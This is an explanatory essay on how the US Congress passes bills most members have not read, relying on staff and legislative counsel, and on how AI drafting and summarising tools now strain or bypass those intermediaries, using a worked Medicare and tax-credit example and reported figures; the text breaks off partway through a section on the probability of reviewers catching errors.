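# Whether AI drafting removes the people who made unread legislation tolerable

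## How legislators pass bills they have not read

Unread legislation is law that passes although most of the legislators voting on it have not read the text and rely on other people's accounts of it. This is normal in the US Congress. To the extent that it works, it does so because knowledgeable intermediaries, most of them congressional staff, understand the wording and can explain it, correct it or object to it before the vote. Congressional offices have begun to use AI tools for drafting and summarising. Whether those tools displace the people who make unread legislation workable depends on what the staff have been doing.

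Members of Congress relied on others to read bills before they had the staff who now do it. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1935 that members leave a bill's details to its committee "because legislation could not go on in any other way". *The Staffer's Error Doctrine* (Cross, 2019) describes three successive arrangements. Congress relied on committees of its own members through the nineteenth century, executive agencies wrote much of the text during the New Deal of the 1930s, and the work moved to Congress's own employees from the 1970s. Committees had a total of 261 aides in 1924, nearly all clerks. By 2009 they had more than 2,200, and individual members employed over 5,800 more. Congress expanded its staff largely to end its dependence on the executive for information and drafting.

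### One bill, from idea to vote

Suppose a member of the House wants Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to pay rural doctors more. The idea usually goes through a drafting chain, the people and tools that turn it into the text the House votes on. The member is involved mainly at the start and the end.

The first link is the member's personal staff. An aide hears the idea in broad terms and then has to "take that, run with it, figure out the details", as one told Cross. At this point the member sees a short memo on the general concept. Sitaraman (2015) points out in *The Origins of Legislation* that the executive branch also often drafts bills itself, so Congress relies on an agent with its own interests before any law exists. Agency officials also give congressional staff confidential technical help with drafts, a practice Brudney (2017) discusses in *Contextualizing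 Shadow Conversations* from experience as chief counsel of a Senate subcommittee. The officials who run Medicare might well see a draft of the rural doctors bill before most members did.

The aide then takes an outline to the legislative counsel, nonpartisan lawyers whom the House employs to turn policy into statutory text. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel grew out of a 1916 experiment in which Middleton Beaman, a Columbia law professor, began helping the tax-writing committee with its bills. Each attorney now handles particular areas of federal law. Medicare is a hard one because, as Cross describes the statute, its formula for paying doctors builds on older formulas that sit elsewhere without a cross-reference. A multiplier much further on, also not mentioned in the formula, can change payments by as much as 18 percent in some years. A bill to raise rural rates might be a few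 lines long, replacing some words of the formula with others, and a member who read every line would still not know what doctors in the district would earn.

Next the bill goes to a committee, whose staff usually specialise in its subject. They listen to interest groups, bargain over provisions and prepare the markup, the session at which committee members debate and amend the bill. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) supplies legal and policy analysis, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what the bill would cost. *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck, 2020) argues that such estimates sometimes matter more to members' understanding of a bill than its text does. Committee staff also write a report that explains the bill section by section, and the legislative counsel contribute the report's comparison with existing law.

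Even committee members may never vote on statutory language. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman 2013) reports staff accounts that several committees, including Senate Finance and House Budget, vote on a "conceptual" document that explains in layman's terms what the bill is meant to do. Eight people mentioned this unprompted, and Gluck and Bressman then confirmed it with staff on those committees.

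Most of the 435 House members sit on other committees and see the bill only when it nears the floor. Their offices may have had the text for a very short time, because committees sometimes hold it back for fear of leaks. Amendments still go through the legislative counsel's lawyers, because the Rules Committee, which controls what members may propose on the floor, frequently refuses to consider any that those lawyers did not draft. An aide gives the member a vote memo covering what the bill contains, who supports and opposes it, and how the staff recommend voting. The member may also get a letter from the sponsor, a fact sheet from party leaders and a notice from the whips, who organize the party's votes.

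Cross interviewed 25 current and former staffers, who had held 75 congressional positions, about how members learn what is in a bill. All 25 named memos and summaries, as well as briefings and conversations, as routine or exclusive sources. Staffers described members reading the text as a consistent habit in three answers, called it exceptional in seven, and did not mention it in nineteen. These total more than 25 because some staffers answered separately for different bosses. Seven staffers spoke of an informal rule that a memo should fit on one page. One aide said that after three months' work on a bill, there might be five to fifteen minutes to brief the member on it. Another described the card that members carry to the floor, about two and a half inches by six or seven, and guessed that about 70 percent of members usually know only what is on it.

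That last figure is one person's impression, and Cross warns that the sample is small and that aides may shade their answers to protect their bosses. Aides may also have stressed their own importance, which would bias the answers in the opposite direction. Still, members have said much the same in public. In 2014 an interviewer asked Representative Jim Moran whether he had read a 1,648-page defence bill. Moran said that of course he had not, and that he trusted the leadership. Asked whether the leaders had read it, he said, "I know their staff has."

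### Whether the staff read it

Moran's confidence is harder to verify than his candour. The best evidence comes from the same study by Gluck and Bressman, who interviewed 137 congressional drafters over five months in 2011 and 2012. They asked each drafter 171 questions, in person or by telephone, and collected more than 4,000 additional comments. Nearly all the drafters were lawyers, working for 26 committees or for the legislative counsel of the two chambers. Fifty-four worked for Democrats, 52 worked for Republicans, and 31 were nonpartisan.

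That is a large share of a population of perhaps 650, but not a random sample. The respondents were volunteers, somewhat older than a comparison group and from higher-ranked law schools. Legislative counsel are over-represented because the researchers were especially persistent in recruiting them. The questions mostly concerned the rules judges use to interpret statutes, so much of the study's evidence on reading and writing comes from unprompted remarks. Such remarks are good evidence that a practice exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

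Respondents said more than sixty times that legislative counsel write much of the statutory language, working from other staff's concepts or bullet points. One respondent, quoted in the second part of the study (Bressman and Gluck 2014), put the share at 99 percent. That figure is surely too high, since Bressman and Gluck also report that committee, leadership and personal staff all do some drafting, and that personal staff are often young and without legal training. But no respondent suggested that members write the text. *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (Nourse and Schacter 2002), an earlier and smaller study of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had already found that senators generally did not.

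Accounts conflict over who reads bills. "Members don't read text. Most committee staff don't read text," one of Gluck and Bressman's respondents said, adding that people work from section-by-section summaries instead. Gluck and Bressman are more guarded and doubt only that members or senior staff read, or could decipher, every textual detail. But a chief of staff and a legislative director told Jones, for *Don't Be Silly* (2013), that reading bills was mainly the staff's job.

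Both accounts can be right if "the staff" means very few people. For the rural doctors' bill, the only people who know the actual wording might be one attorney in the legislative counsel's office, a committee aide or two, and an official at the agency. This is an inference, since none of these researchers counted the readers of particular bills. If it is correct, unread legislation depends on far fewer people than Moran's answer implies, and losing even one of them could matter.

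Knowledge is also split within that layer. Respondents to Gluck and Bressman's survey regarded committee and personal staff as the experts on the subject and the legislative counsel as the experts on text. The House counsel's office, describing itself in the Budget Counsel Reference Directory, says its attorneys also strive for a high level of substantive expertise in their areas. Even so, the person who knows what the rural payment policy is for is usually not the person who knows how the formula works, so the two have to talk. Manning (2015) calls the survey's findings illuminating but disputes what judges should conclude from them about the intentions of Congress.

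### The nonpartisan offices

Many observers would say that the process in the example barely exists any more. Party leaders now often assemble huge bills outside the committees and bring them to the floor quickly. Cross and Gluck answer that the experts still do their work, but earlier and further from public view. A bill released shortly before a vote may contain sections that the legislative counsel drafted and CBO costed long before.

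Cross and Gluck study nine nonpartisan institutions with more than 5,000 employees. Besides CRS, CBO and the legislative counsel, these include the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who estimate the revenue effects of tax bills, and the parliamentarians, who rule on procedure and decide which committee gets a bill. The Government Accountability Office audits the executive. One commission advises on Medicare and another on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel arranges enacted laws into the US Code, sometimes moving or editing words after members have voted on them. Cross and Gluck see a deliberate division of labour, in which members and their political aides settle the substance and the nonpartisan offices choose the words. Spreading the work over several offices also keeps any one party or leader from controlling all of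 it.

Between 2017 and 2019, Cross and Gluck interviewed more than twenty people with key roles in these offices, and they drew on over thirty earlier interviews with nonpartisan staff. Because people tend to think well of the place they work, they also interviewed twenty partisan aides as a check. Their description seems sound, but even if Congress as an institution is still informed, an individual member may know almost nothing about the bill at hand. Cross and Gluck also say that the newer way of legislating leads to more mistakes and gaps. Members who do not read a bill's text have little to rely on besides its explanatory material, and Gluck and Bressman's respondents said that this material is scarcer and worse for bills that leaders steer around the committees.

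### The case for delegated reading

Cross thinks legislators leave bills unread mainly because they lack the expertise to understand them. Voters elect generalists, who must decide on defence, farming and medicine alike, while the statutes they amend have become specialist documents. More reading time would not solve this. Representative John Conyers made the point in 2009, when he asked what good it did to read a thousand-page bill without "two days and two lawyers" to find out what it meant. The usual excuse is that members are busy, to which the legal scholar Hanah Metchis Volokh replies that legislating is their job, so they should make time for it.

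The argument is that specialists read bills better than legislators do. Shobe (2014) goes further, arguing that federal statutes improved over four decades because professional researchers and drafters took over work that Congress had once lacked the capacity to do well. Jones also considers it acceptable for members not to read bills. A Cato Institute essay likewise questions whether every member should read every bill, but it warns that staff summaries often omit details that matter. It compares them to a plain description of a computer program, which explains what the program is supposed to do, though you have to look at the source code to learn whether it will crash. The argument from specialisation therefore works only if somebody trustworthy has read the bill itself.

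The people who brief legislators are trustworthy partly because they do it repeatedly. An aide briefs the same member on vote after vote, and a committee's staff deal with the same offices for years, so anyone who writes a misleading summary loses credibility on the next bill. Reputations also circulate, and seventeen of Gluck and Bressman's respondents volunteered that a staffer's identity, age or experience affects how colleagues regard the explanatory material that person writes. The member can also fire an aide. One respondent said staff "don't keep their jobs if they disagree with members", and the group as a whole rejected the judges' worry about "sneaky" staffers who slip in their own views.

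They have an interest in saying so. The threat of dismissal deters only problems that are likely to be discovered, and in a bill few people have read, that requires a second knowledgeable person to notice them. It also does not reach the legislative counsel, who write most of the words, because they do not answer directly to individual members. Cross, who spent six years as a drafter and defends delegation as necessary, still wants courts to check that the staff's wording has not defeated the purpose members approved.

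The defence of unread legislation therefore rests on what the intermediaries do for a member who has not read the bill. They correct errors, as when the attorney notices that the new rural rate conflicts with the distant multiplier. They know things that nobody has written down, such as why an earlier Congress left a phrase vague. Some of Gluck and Bressman's respondents were already worried about losing this knowledge to staff turnover. One of the intermediaries can answer for the text when a member asks what a clause does. They can also warn about a provision before the vote, whereas members have sometimes discovered only afterwards what they had approved.

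AI drafting could affect each of these functions differently, and there are two views of the overall result. One is that it only widens an old gap in legislative review, since members were not reading the bills anyway. The other is that it makes legislators' approval a formality, because the summaries they rely on may no longer come from anyone who understands the text.

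## Where AI enters the drafting of laws

AI has entered the drafting of laws mostly in the offices of members of Congress, before the legislative counsel see a draft. The counsel have kept their jobs, and the House has hired more of them, but some of the drafts they now receive come from chatbots. The House counsel have also begun to test AI themselves. In some state legislatures, where members have no aides, AI does work that nobody did for them before. A few governments plan to have AI write what their experts write now.

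### Drafts from members' offices

In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to write a resolution about AI, which he called the first federal legislation written by AI. McQue writes in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that this was an oddity at the time but that the practice has since spread. By April 2026 the House's chief administrative officer had conditionally approved Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for staff, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). Senate staff could use Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT.

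The U.S. House of Representatives bought 6,000 Copilot licences in the summer of 2025. A speaker at a House hearing that December said that 150 member offices had licences and that every office could get them from January. About half of the 6,000 were in use when The Washington Post looked into the matter later in 2026, in a story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The House released a secure chatbot to all its staff in June 2026, according to the House Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The office's trainers had also begun teaching a class called "AI and Legislative Writing".

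These numbers measure access to AI, and much of its use has little to do with legislation. One press secretary asks Claude for the names of local television stations. But The Philadelphia Inquirer also quotes a Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. House guidance permits this as long as AI does not finalise the text. Many staff don't know what the guidance permits. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told appropriators that staff had told her this in every training session she had given on Capitol Hill. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps Congress adopt technology.

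Some members have gone beyond general chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot" and used it for a plan of $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. Some budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, and under the Byrd Rule every provision in such a bill must affect the budget. The bot sifts documents and generates text meant to comply with the rule. It provides an early guess, but the Senate parliamentarian still advises on whether the text complies.

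More often, the legislative counsel deals with an aide who has used an ordinary chatbot. Suppose the aide working on the rural doctors' bill asks one for statutory text. Previously, the attorney in the counsel's office would have received a visibly unfinished outline and asked the aide what the member wanted. The chatbot's draft looks finished, and the attorney has to work out which choices the member made and which came from the chatbot, then check every term and citation.

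That would explain what Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico in August 2026. Someone who has advised the House counsel's office on technology told him that its lawyers spend more time repairing AI drafts than it would take to write the bills "from scratch". Dahlkamp spoke to eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting told him that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

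The comparison of times is one unnamed person's judgement, not a measurement. It is plausible because the errors people described, such as writing a tax credit where the member wanted a grant, are hard to spot on a quick reading. It may not hold for software built for drafting statutes, since offices were mostly using publicly available general chatbots, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*.

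Congress received drafts that needed heavy repair before chatbots existed. The Next Web reports that Warren Burke, who heads the counsel's office, told appropriators in March 2026 that text from outside entities, "human or computer", often takes significantly longer to review and revise. Interest groups and agencies have long supplied such text, and chatbots now let interns supply it too. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) likewise treats the surge in AI-generated drafts as the latest stage of a long decline in Congress's ability to have experts work on policy before it becomes statutory text.

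This supports the view that AI widens an old gap, but it also makes the gap more serious than that phrase suggests. Cross and Gluck defended the modern Congress on the grounds that experts still do their work, only earlier and out of sight. If they are right, most of the remaining protection lies in that early stage, which is also when the AI drafts arrive.

### Whether the counsel's workload has grown

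Burke has given Congress two figures for the growth in requests that look contradictory. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, from April 2025, reports a 72 percent rise, from 3,271 requests in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of the current one. Politico repeated that figure in August 2026. The Next Web compares it with the totals Burke gave in March 2026 for the first 13 months, when the office received 23,239 requests, up 5.7 percent from 21,979 over the same period of the previous Congress.

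Both can be right, since the 13 months include the 60 days. Outside those 60 days, there were 17,616 requests in the current Congress and 18,708 in the previous one. So if the office counted requests the same way both times, demand after the opening rush was about 6 percent lower than in the previous Congress. Members seem to have sent their requests earlier, without sending many more.

The 72 percent figure is therefore poor evidence of a surge in AI-drafted bills, and Burke did not attribute it to AI. The number of bills had also been climbing for years, and chatbots did not drive most of that growth. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, which ended about five weeks after ChatGPT was released. They introduced 10,564 in the next Congress.

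The 5.7 percent figure is a better guide to demand, but it can't show that AI has done no harm. It covers requests only up to about the beginning of February 2026, when Copilot had just become available to every House office and the House's own chatbot was four months away. It is also a count of requests, but the lawyers complain about the time each one takes. If a tenth of the drafts took twice as long, the office would have 10 percent more work and the count would not change.

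Recording hours per request, separately for clients who bring their own text, would come much closer to answering the question. Burke said in March that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term. Five months later, Politico's sources described this as already happening. They may well be right, but no published figure yet covers the period they described.

### Text that passes without legal review

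An overloaded office has to decide which requests deserve a lawyer's time. In April 2025, Burke announced one response, the office's first "formatting only" track. A client who already has legislative text can ask the office to put it into proper bill form without legal review.

Burke reasoned that proposals serve various legitimate goals and that not every client wants a full review. Some members, presumably, introduce bills only to make a point. The track lets attorneys concentrate on the clients who do want a full review. It also helps the Clerk of the House and the Government Publishing Office, which otherwise have to process text that the counsel did not prepare.

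This track doesn't depend on AI, but AI makes it usable by far more people. An aide without legal training could seldom write statutory language and had to go to an attorney, who might notice that the new rural rate conflicted with the distant multiplier. With a chatbot, the same aide can have a page of plausible text within a minute and ask only for formatting. The resulting bill looks like any other, but the attorney down the corridor who understands the Medicare formula has never seen it.

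This route bypasses the counsel without anyone dismissing the lawyers or even deciding that they are unnecessary. Burke gave no count of the requests on the track, so it is unclear how much it is used. An introduced bill is also still far from enactment. In the previous Congress the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. A bill that advances normally goes to a committee, where the staff and the counsel work on the text again. The Rules Committee also often refuses floor amendments that the counsel did not draft, although it is unclear whether formatting alone would satisfy the committee.

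The danger is greatest when text skips those stages. Party leaders might add an introduced bill to a large package shortly before a vote, assuming that its wording had been reviewed long before. Cross and Gluck's account of sections drafted and costed well in advance depends on that earlier work having been done. Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House, told McQue about a similar shortcut. If a lobbyist gets an AI draft to a committee chair, it could then pass without any lawyer reviewing it. Priestley knew of no case in which this had happened.

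Politico likewise reported that no bill voted on by either chamber of Congress had turned out to be entirely AI-written. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bills written partly by AI. A staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it, and a single chatbot-written clause in a long bill would be very hard to trace.

The House may also let members' staff do more themselves. According to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026), a drafting study by the Clerk and the counsel's office proposed a portal where offices could track their requests and a simple editor for changing the non-legal text of a draft. The editor would save the lawyers some trivial work. Its safety depends on who decides which words are non-legal, because aides need the lawyers partly to make that judgment reliably.

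### AI in the counsel's own office

The House has been hiring more drafting lawyers. It employed 47 in 2018, 73 in April 2025 and 78 by the figures Burke gave in March 2026, although their average experience has fallen. The office took on 11 attorneys in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with a typical four to six. Reporting on Congress and the states describes lawyers with too much to repair, and text that could reach a vote without their review. None of it describes a legislature that has replaced its counsel with AI.

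The counsel already have one AI tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which uses natural language processing to show how a bill would change the US Code. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, described it to Politico as the House's first AI tool. It returns an error when it cannot confidently place a change, and so, Hershowitz said, it does not hallucinate. For the rural doctors' bill, it would display the payment formula with the new words in place, which is far more useful to a reader than instructions to strike and insert text. It presumably would not show how a multiplier elsewhere in the statute affects the result. The Senate is piloting the suite.

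The office has moved more slowly with chatbots. A group of its staff is evaluating Copilot, mainly to make work such as legal research more efficient, according to The Next Web's report on Burke's testimony. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the legislative counsel cannot use commercially available AI. Given the Copilot trial, that is a little too absolute, but the imbalance matters. Aides have easier access to chatbots than the office's attorneys do, but when they ask for a first draft, they often can't see that the chatbot has chosen the wrong kind of subsidy, a mistake an attorney can recognize.

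Wilson proposed a $650,000 fund for eight support agencies, including $50,000 for the office to compare at least two AI platforms in tests led by the people who do the substantive work. The office's share is small beside the $18.4 million it requested for the 2026 fiscal year. Wilson was more doubtful about a $5.4 million AI platform for the Congressional Research Service. The acting Librarian of Congress had argued for it at a House hearing, but had also said that the service could not accept a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, so the platform would sit unused, and that the service still had thousands of bills without summaries after years of testing AI on them.

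The acting Librarian's concern is that members' trust in the service depends on its work being reliable. But a member with no official summary will probably read another account of the bill, possibly a chatbot's, and an expert's caution does nothing to improve that account. So an AI summary that an analyst has checked should be judged against what the member would otherwise read.

### Legislators with no staff

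Lawmakers in South Dakota have no full-time staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Amber Hulse, a Republican in the state Senate, uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, gave The Economist (2026) the usual reason: a heavy workload and no staff to help with it.

A legislator without staff has no aide for a chatbot to replace. Without the chatbot, the legislator may draft the bill alone in the evening or use a lobbyist's draft. Even legislators with assistants do not always get good drafts. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them, though he added that more senior staff vet those early drafts. A legislator without staff has to do the vetting too.

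These states do have some experts. South Dakota's nonpartisan Legislative Research Council drafts bills for members, but it is unclear how much of Hulse's AI-written text its staff rework. If they rework most of it, she is like a congressional aide who sends a chatbot's draft to the House counsel, and such drafts could overload the council's staff in the same way.

AI can also lead a legislator to people who know the subject. Priestley, who has no paid staff either, used language models to examine how other states protect the data they hold, and found a California law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved, and introduced a bill modeled on the law. Priestley says she asks another person to review what she develops with AI, and that she does not know how many colleagues are "just blindly asking ChatGPT for things".

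AI use is growing fast among the staff that state legislatures do have. According to The Economist, a National Conference of State Legislatures survey found that 44 percent of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024. Staff work ranges from transcribing hearings to drafting tax clauses, so the survey cannot show how much law begins with AI. It also does not bear directly on Hulse's situation. A longer-term risk there is that a legislature that gets by on chatbots will see less reason ever to hire aides, which would not appear in job-loss statistics.

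### Governments that want AI to do the drafting

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead the design and running of an AI system for lawmaking. Officials promised in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet* that the system would speed up the legislative process by up to 70 percent by cutting the time needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. In January 2026, UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) announced a white paper on the plan, which the government wrote with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC.

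The language had become more careful by then. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists human oversight and a preference for clear, coherent legislation over "faster law" among the white paper's principles. At Davos, the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that responsibility and authority must remain "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). A government could honour these intentions while employing very few people who know what a given law says. The UAE is also a poor guide to unread legislation because its Federal National Council has only an advisory role, so the country has no equivalent of the member of Congress who votes based on an aide's memo.

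In the United States, AI comes closest to replacing people in work on regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write under powers Congress has given them. McQue reports that Virginia's governor ordered state agencies in July 2025 to use software from a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, to find rules they could streamline. McQue also names the US Department of Education as a user of Vulcan's tools, but the company's chief executive denied this in a comment on the article.

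The US Department of Transportation went further and planned to have AI write the rules. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026 from department records and interviews with six staffers. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. One employee took this to mean that their job would be proofreading. The presenter had Gemini produce a sample proposal on a topic from the audience, and one staffer recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

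Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted proposals to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior government technology officials were sceptical, and one of them dismissed the claim as marketing.

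A weak draft regulation faces checks that a weak bill does not. The White House reviews important rules, the public can usually comment on a proposal, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency's decision was not reasoned. Congress does not have to give reasons for a statute, so an AI draft would face fewer checks if a legislature adopted the department's method. Even with the checks on regulations, somebody at the agency has to understand the rule well enough to answer the comments and defend it in court.

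The department has fewer such people since President Trump returned to office, with a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. The losses came from the administration's cuts to the federal workforce, not from AI. But the plan would make it easier to leave the posts empty, and congressional staff would then have fewer people in the department to ask for help with a draft.

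## Catching mistakes before a bill becomes law

Catching errors is the part of the intermediaries' work that AI is most likely to take over. Software already does some of the mechanical checking, and better models will probably do more of it. But many of the errors counsel catch are mismatches between a bill's text and what the member wanted, which a reader with only the text cannot see. Congress could also miss more errors if it replaced several human readers with one AI reader, even if the AI was better than any one of them.

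### How counsel correct a draft

Suppose the aide working on the rural doctors' bill returns to the legislative counsel with a chatbot's draft of another proposal. Some patients in the district drive for hours to see a doctor, and the member wants to give their households $2,000 a year towards the cost. The draft creates a $2,000 tax deduction.

The attorney would begin by asking what the member is trying to do, including who should get the money and how the bill should treat people who owe no tax. TaxProf Blog recounts that Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, used to question staff closely in this way before writing any text. The answers determine the legal instrument. According to The Next Web, Wade Ballou, who headed the counsel's office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that a pot of money might need to be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or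 a grant, and that AI would miss such nuances.

The attorney then tests the definitions on awkward cases, such as a patient who lives in the district for half the year, and checks that each cross-reference leads to the right provision. The attorney also traces how the new words would affect existing laws, which is how someone would find the distant multiplier in the Medicare formula. In practice these steps overlap, because a conflict with existing law may send the aide back to ask the member a new question about aims.

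A deduction reduces a household's taxable income, so its value depends on the household's tax rate, while a credit reduces the tax itself. A nonrefundable credit can't reduce the tax below zero, but a refundable one pays the household any credit left over.

| Household | $2,000 deduction | $2,000 nonrefundable credit | $2,000 refundable credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owes no tax | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
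| In the 12 percent bracket | $240 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| In the 37 percent bracket | $740 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

These figures hold if both taxpaying households owe at least $2,000, the whole deduction falls within one bracket, and the benefit does not shrink at higher incomes. Under the chatbot's deduction, the richest household gets three times as much as the middle one, and the household that may be least able to afford the drive gets nothing. The three versions would cost the Treasury $980, $4,000 and $6,000 for these three households, so an aide might also notice the mistake if the official cost estimate looked too low.

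Ballou's other two options are an exclusion and a grant. An exclusion leaves some income untaxed, which might help if an employer paid for the travel but not if the household paid for it. A grant could arrive before the trip, but an agency would have to run it and Congress would usually have to appropriate the money.

A proofreader would find nothing wrong with any of these drafts, which don't need to contain the word "refundable." The tax code groups refundable and nonrefundable credits in different places, and a separate section limits the nonrefundable ones to the tax owed. Where the drafter inserts the new credit can therefore determine whether the poorest household gets $2,000 or nothing.

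A chatbot could also ask the attorney's questions. TaxProf Blog suggests that Congress might recover some lost expertise if staff discussed policy with AI rather than using it as the only step between an idea and a bill. But an aide who asks for bill text will usually get it, and has no particular reason to ask for the questions first.

### What a draft leaves out

Someone who works with the counsel's office gave Politico another example, which The Next Web also reports. If a bill defines "State" as only the 50 states, people in Washington DC and tribal nations may lose access to the programme it creates. The definition looks careful, and a reader from one of the 50 states might not question it. The Medicare statute already has a definition of "State" that includes Washington and several territories, so a chatbot that added this narrower one to the rural doctors' bill could accidentally restrict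 the programme.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about reliance on legal AI, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An invented citation is an error of commission, and a reviewer can look it up. An omission leaves nothing to look up, and the paper argues that a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work the AI was supposed to do.

That argument is too strong for omissions that recur. An attorney who has seen the "State" problem before will ask about Washington and the tribes every time, and a checklist or an AI tool could prompt the same question. It is more convincing for omissions peculiar to one bill. No general checklist would include the multiplier that the Medicare payment formula omits, so somebody has to know about it already or read the surrounding law.

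### References and existing law

Wrong references should be easier to deal with, because software can look them up. Ari Hershowitz, the technologist who has worked with the counsel's office, told Politico that wrong references were "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

In *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap*, Bansal, Jindal and Wang (2026) tested how much it helps AI models to look things up. They work for Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher that runs a version of the system they tested. They gave three Claude models 153 bills from Idaho and New Jersey and asked for an exact copy of each in the publisher's format, with every citation matched to its official identifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model working alone scored 0.806 overall but only 0.232 on matching citations. The weakest model scored 0.948 overall with a lookup tool, other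 software and a separate agent for each part of the job.

The tool was not enough by itself. With the same tools, the weakest model scored 0.10 on citations when a single agent ran the whole conversion and 0.80 when one agent handled only citations.

The models in this experiment were copying bills rather than writing them, and they could not have known many of the identifiers without looking them up. Their low scores therefore don't measure how often a chatbot cites the wrong section of the US Code. The experiment does suggest that aides using an ordinary chatbot are getting worse references than current technology allows. It doesn't address the harder problem of whether the drafter chose the right provision to cite, because a lookup can confirm only which provision a citation leads to.

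Tracing effects across several laws is harder still. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes an AI audit of Greek legislation that will probably miss circular references running through two documents, because the model can't take in the whole chain at once. This is a prediction, not a measured failure rate, and a model that can take in more text or search the legal code should do better.

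When the House's Comparative Print Suite cannot place a change, it returns an error and a person takes over. Charlotte Lee, one of its designers, told a House hearing that the suite prompted users to verify the changes it could not compute, according to First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*. The attorney therefore knows which passage to check, whereas a chatbot's draft usually comes with no such warning. But the suite's job is much narrower than a chatbot's. It would put the $2,000 deduction in the right place in the tax code without detecting that a deduction was the wrong instrument.

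### What the Congressional Research Service found

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) ran Congress's largest reported test of AI on legislation. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee on June 25, 2026 that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 percent of the resulting summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The news and data service Legis1 gives the total as 3,000 summaries, which would mean that fewer than 90 met the standards.

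The 97 percent of summaries that failed were not necessarily false, because an accurate summary could still fail for being incoherent or dwelling on something irrelevant. If a summary had a 41 percent chance of meeting each of the four standards, independently of the others, it would have less than a 3 percent chance of meeting them all. Reports of the hearing don't break down the failures or include how many first drafts by human analysts would pass.

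Summarising also differs from drafting, because a summariser decides what matters in an existing text, while a drafter finds words to achieve an aim. Both need to know which details are important, so the result is some reason for caution about AI drafting. But a model that writes poor summaries by CRS's standards might still draft a decent clause, or the reverse.

Another problem is that the two years of testing probably included models that are now well out of date, though CRS's public account does not name them. CRS was already developing five models for bill summaries in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). One model could also have done much better than the average of all six. But if each wrote a sixth of the 3,000 summaries, even a model that wrote every acceptable one would have passed less than 18 percent of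 the time.

Results for current models would be far more useful. The Congressional Research Service plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large AI models, includes a benchmark with 3,269 congressional bills, but another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the summaries, so a high score is weaker evidence than an analyst's approval. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes a drafting experiment with ChatGPT and Grok on a defence procurement bill. One bill is too few to establish an error rate, and nobody seems to have published an error rate for statutory text that a 2026 model wrote.

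In the meantime, CRS is breaking the work of summarising into steps to see where AI can help. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* gives Donfried's example of a tool that would pick out the bills heading for a floor vote, so that analysts, who would still do the reading, could summarise those first.

### The arithmetic of several readers

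The chance of catching flaws in a bill depends on how many people check it and how good each one is at spotting them. If each of *n* readers independently notices a given flaw with probability *p*, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

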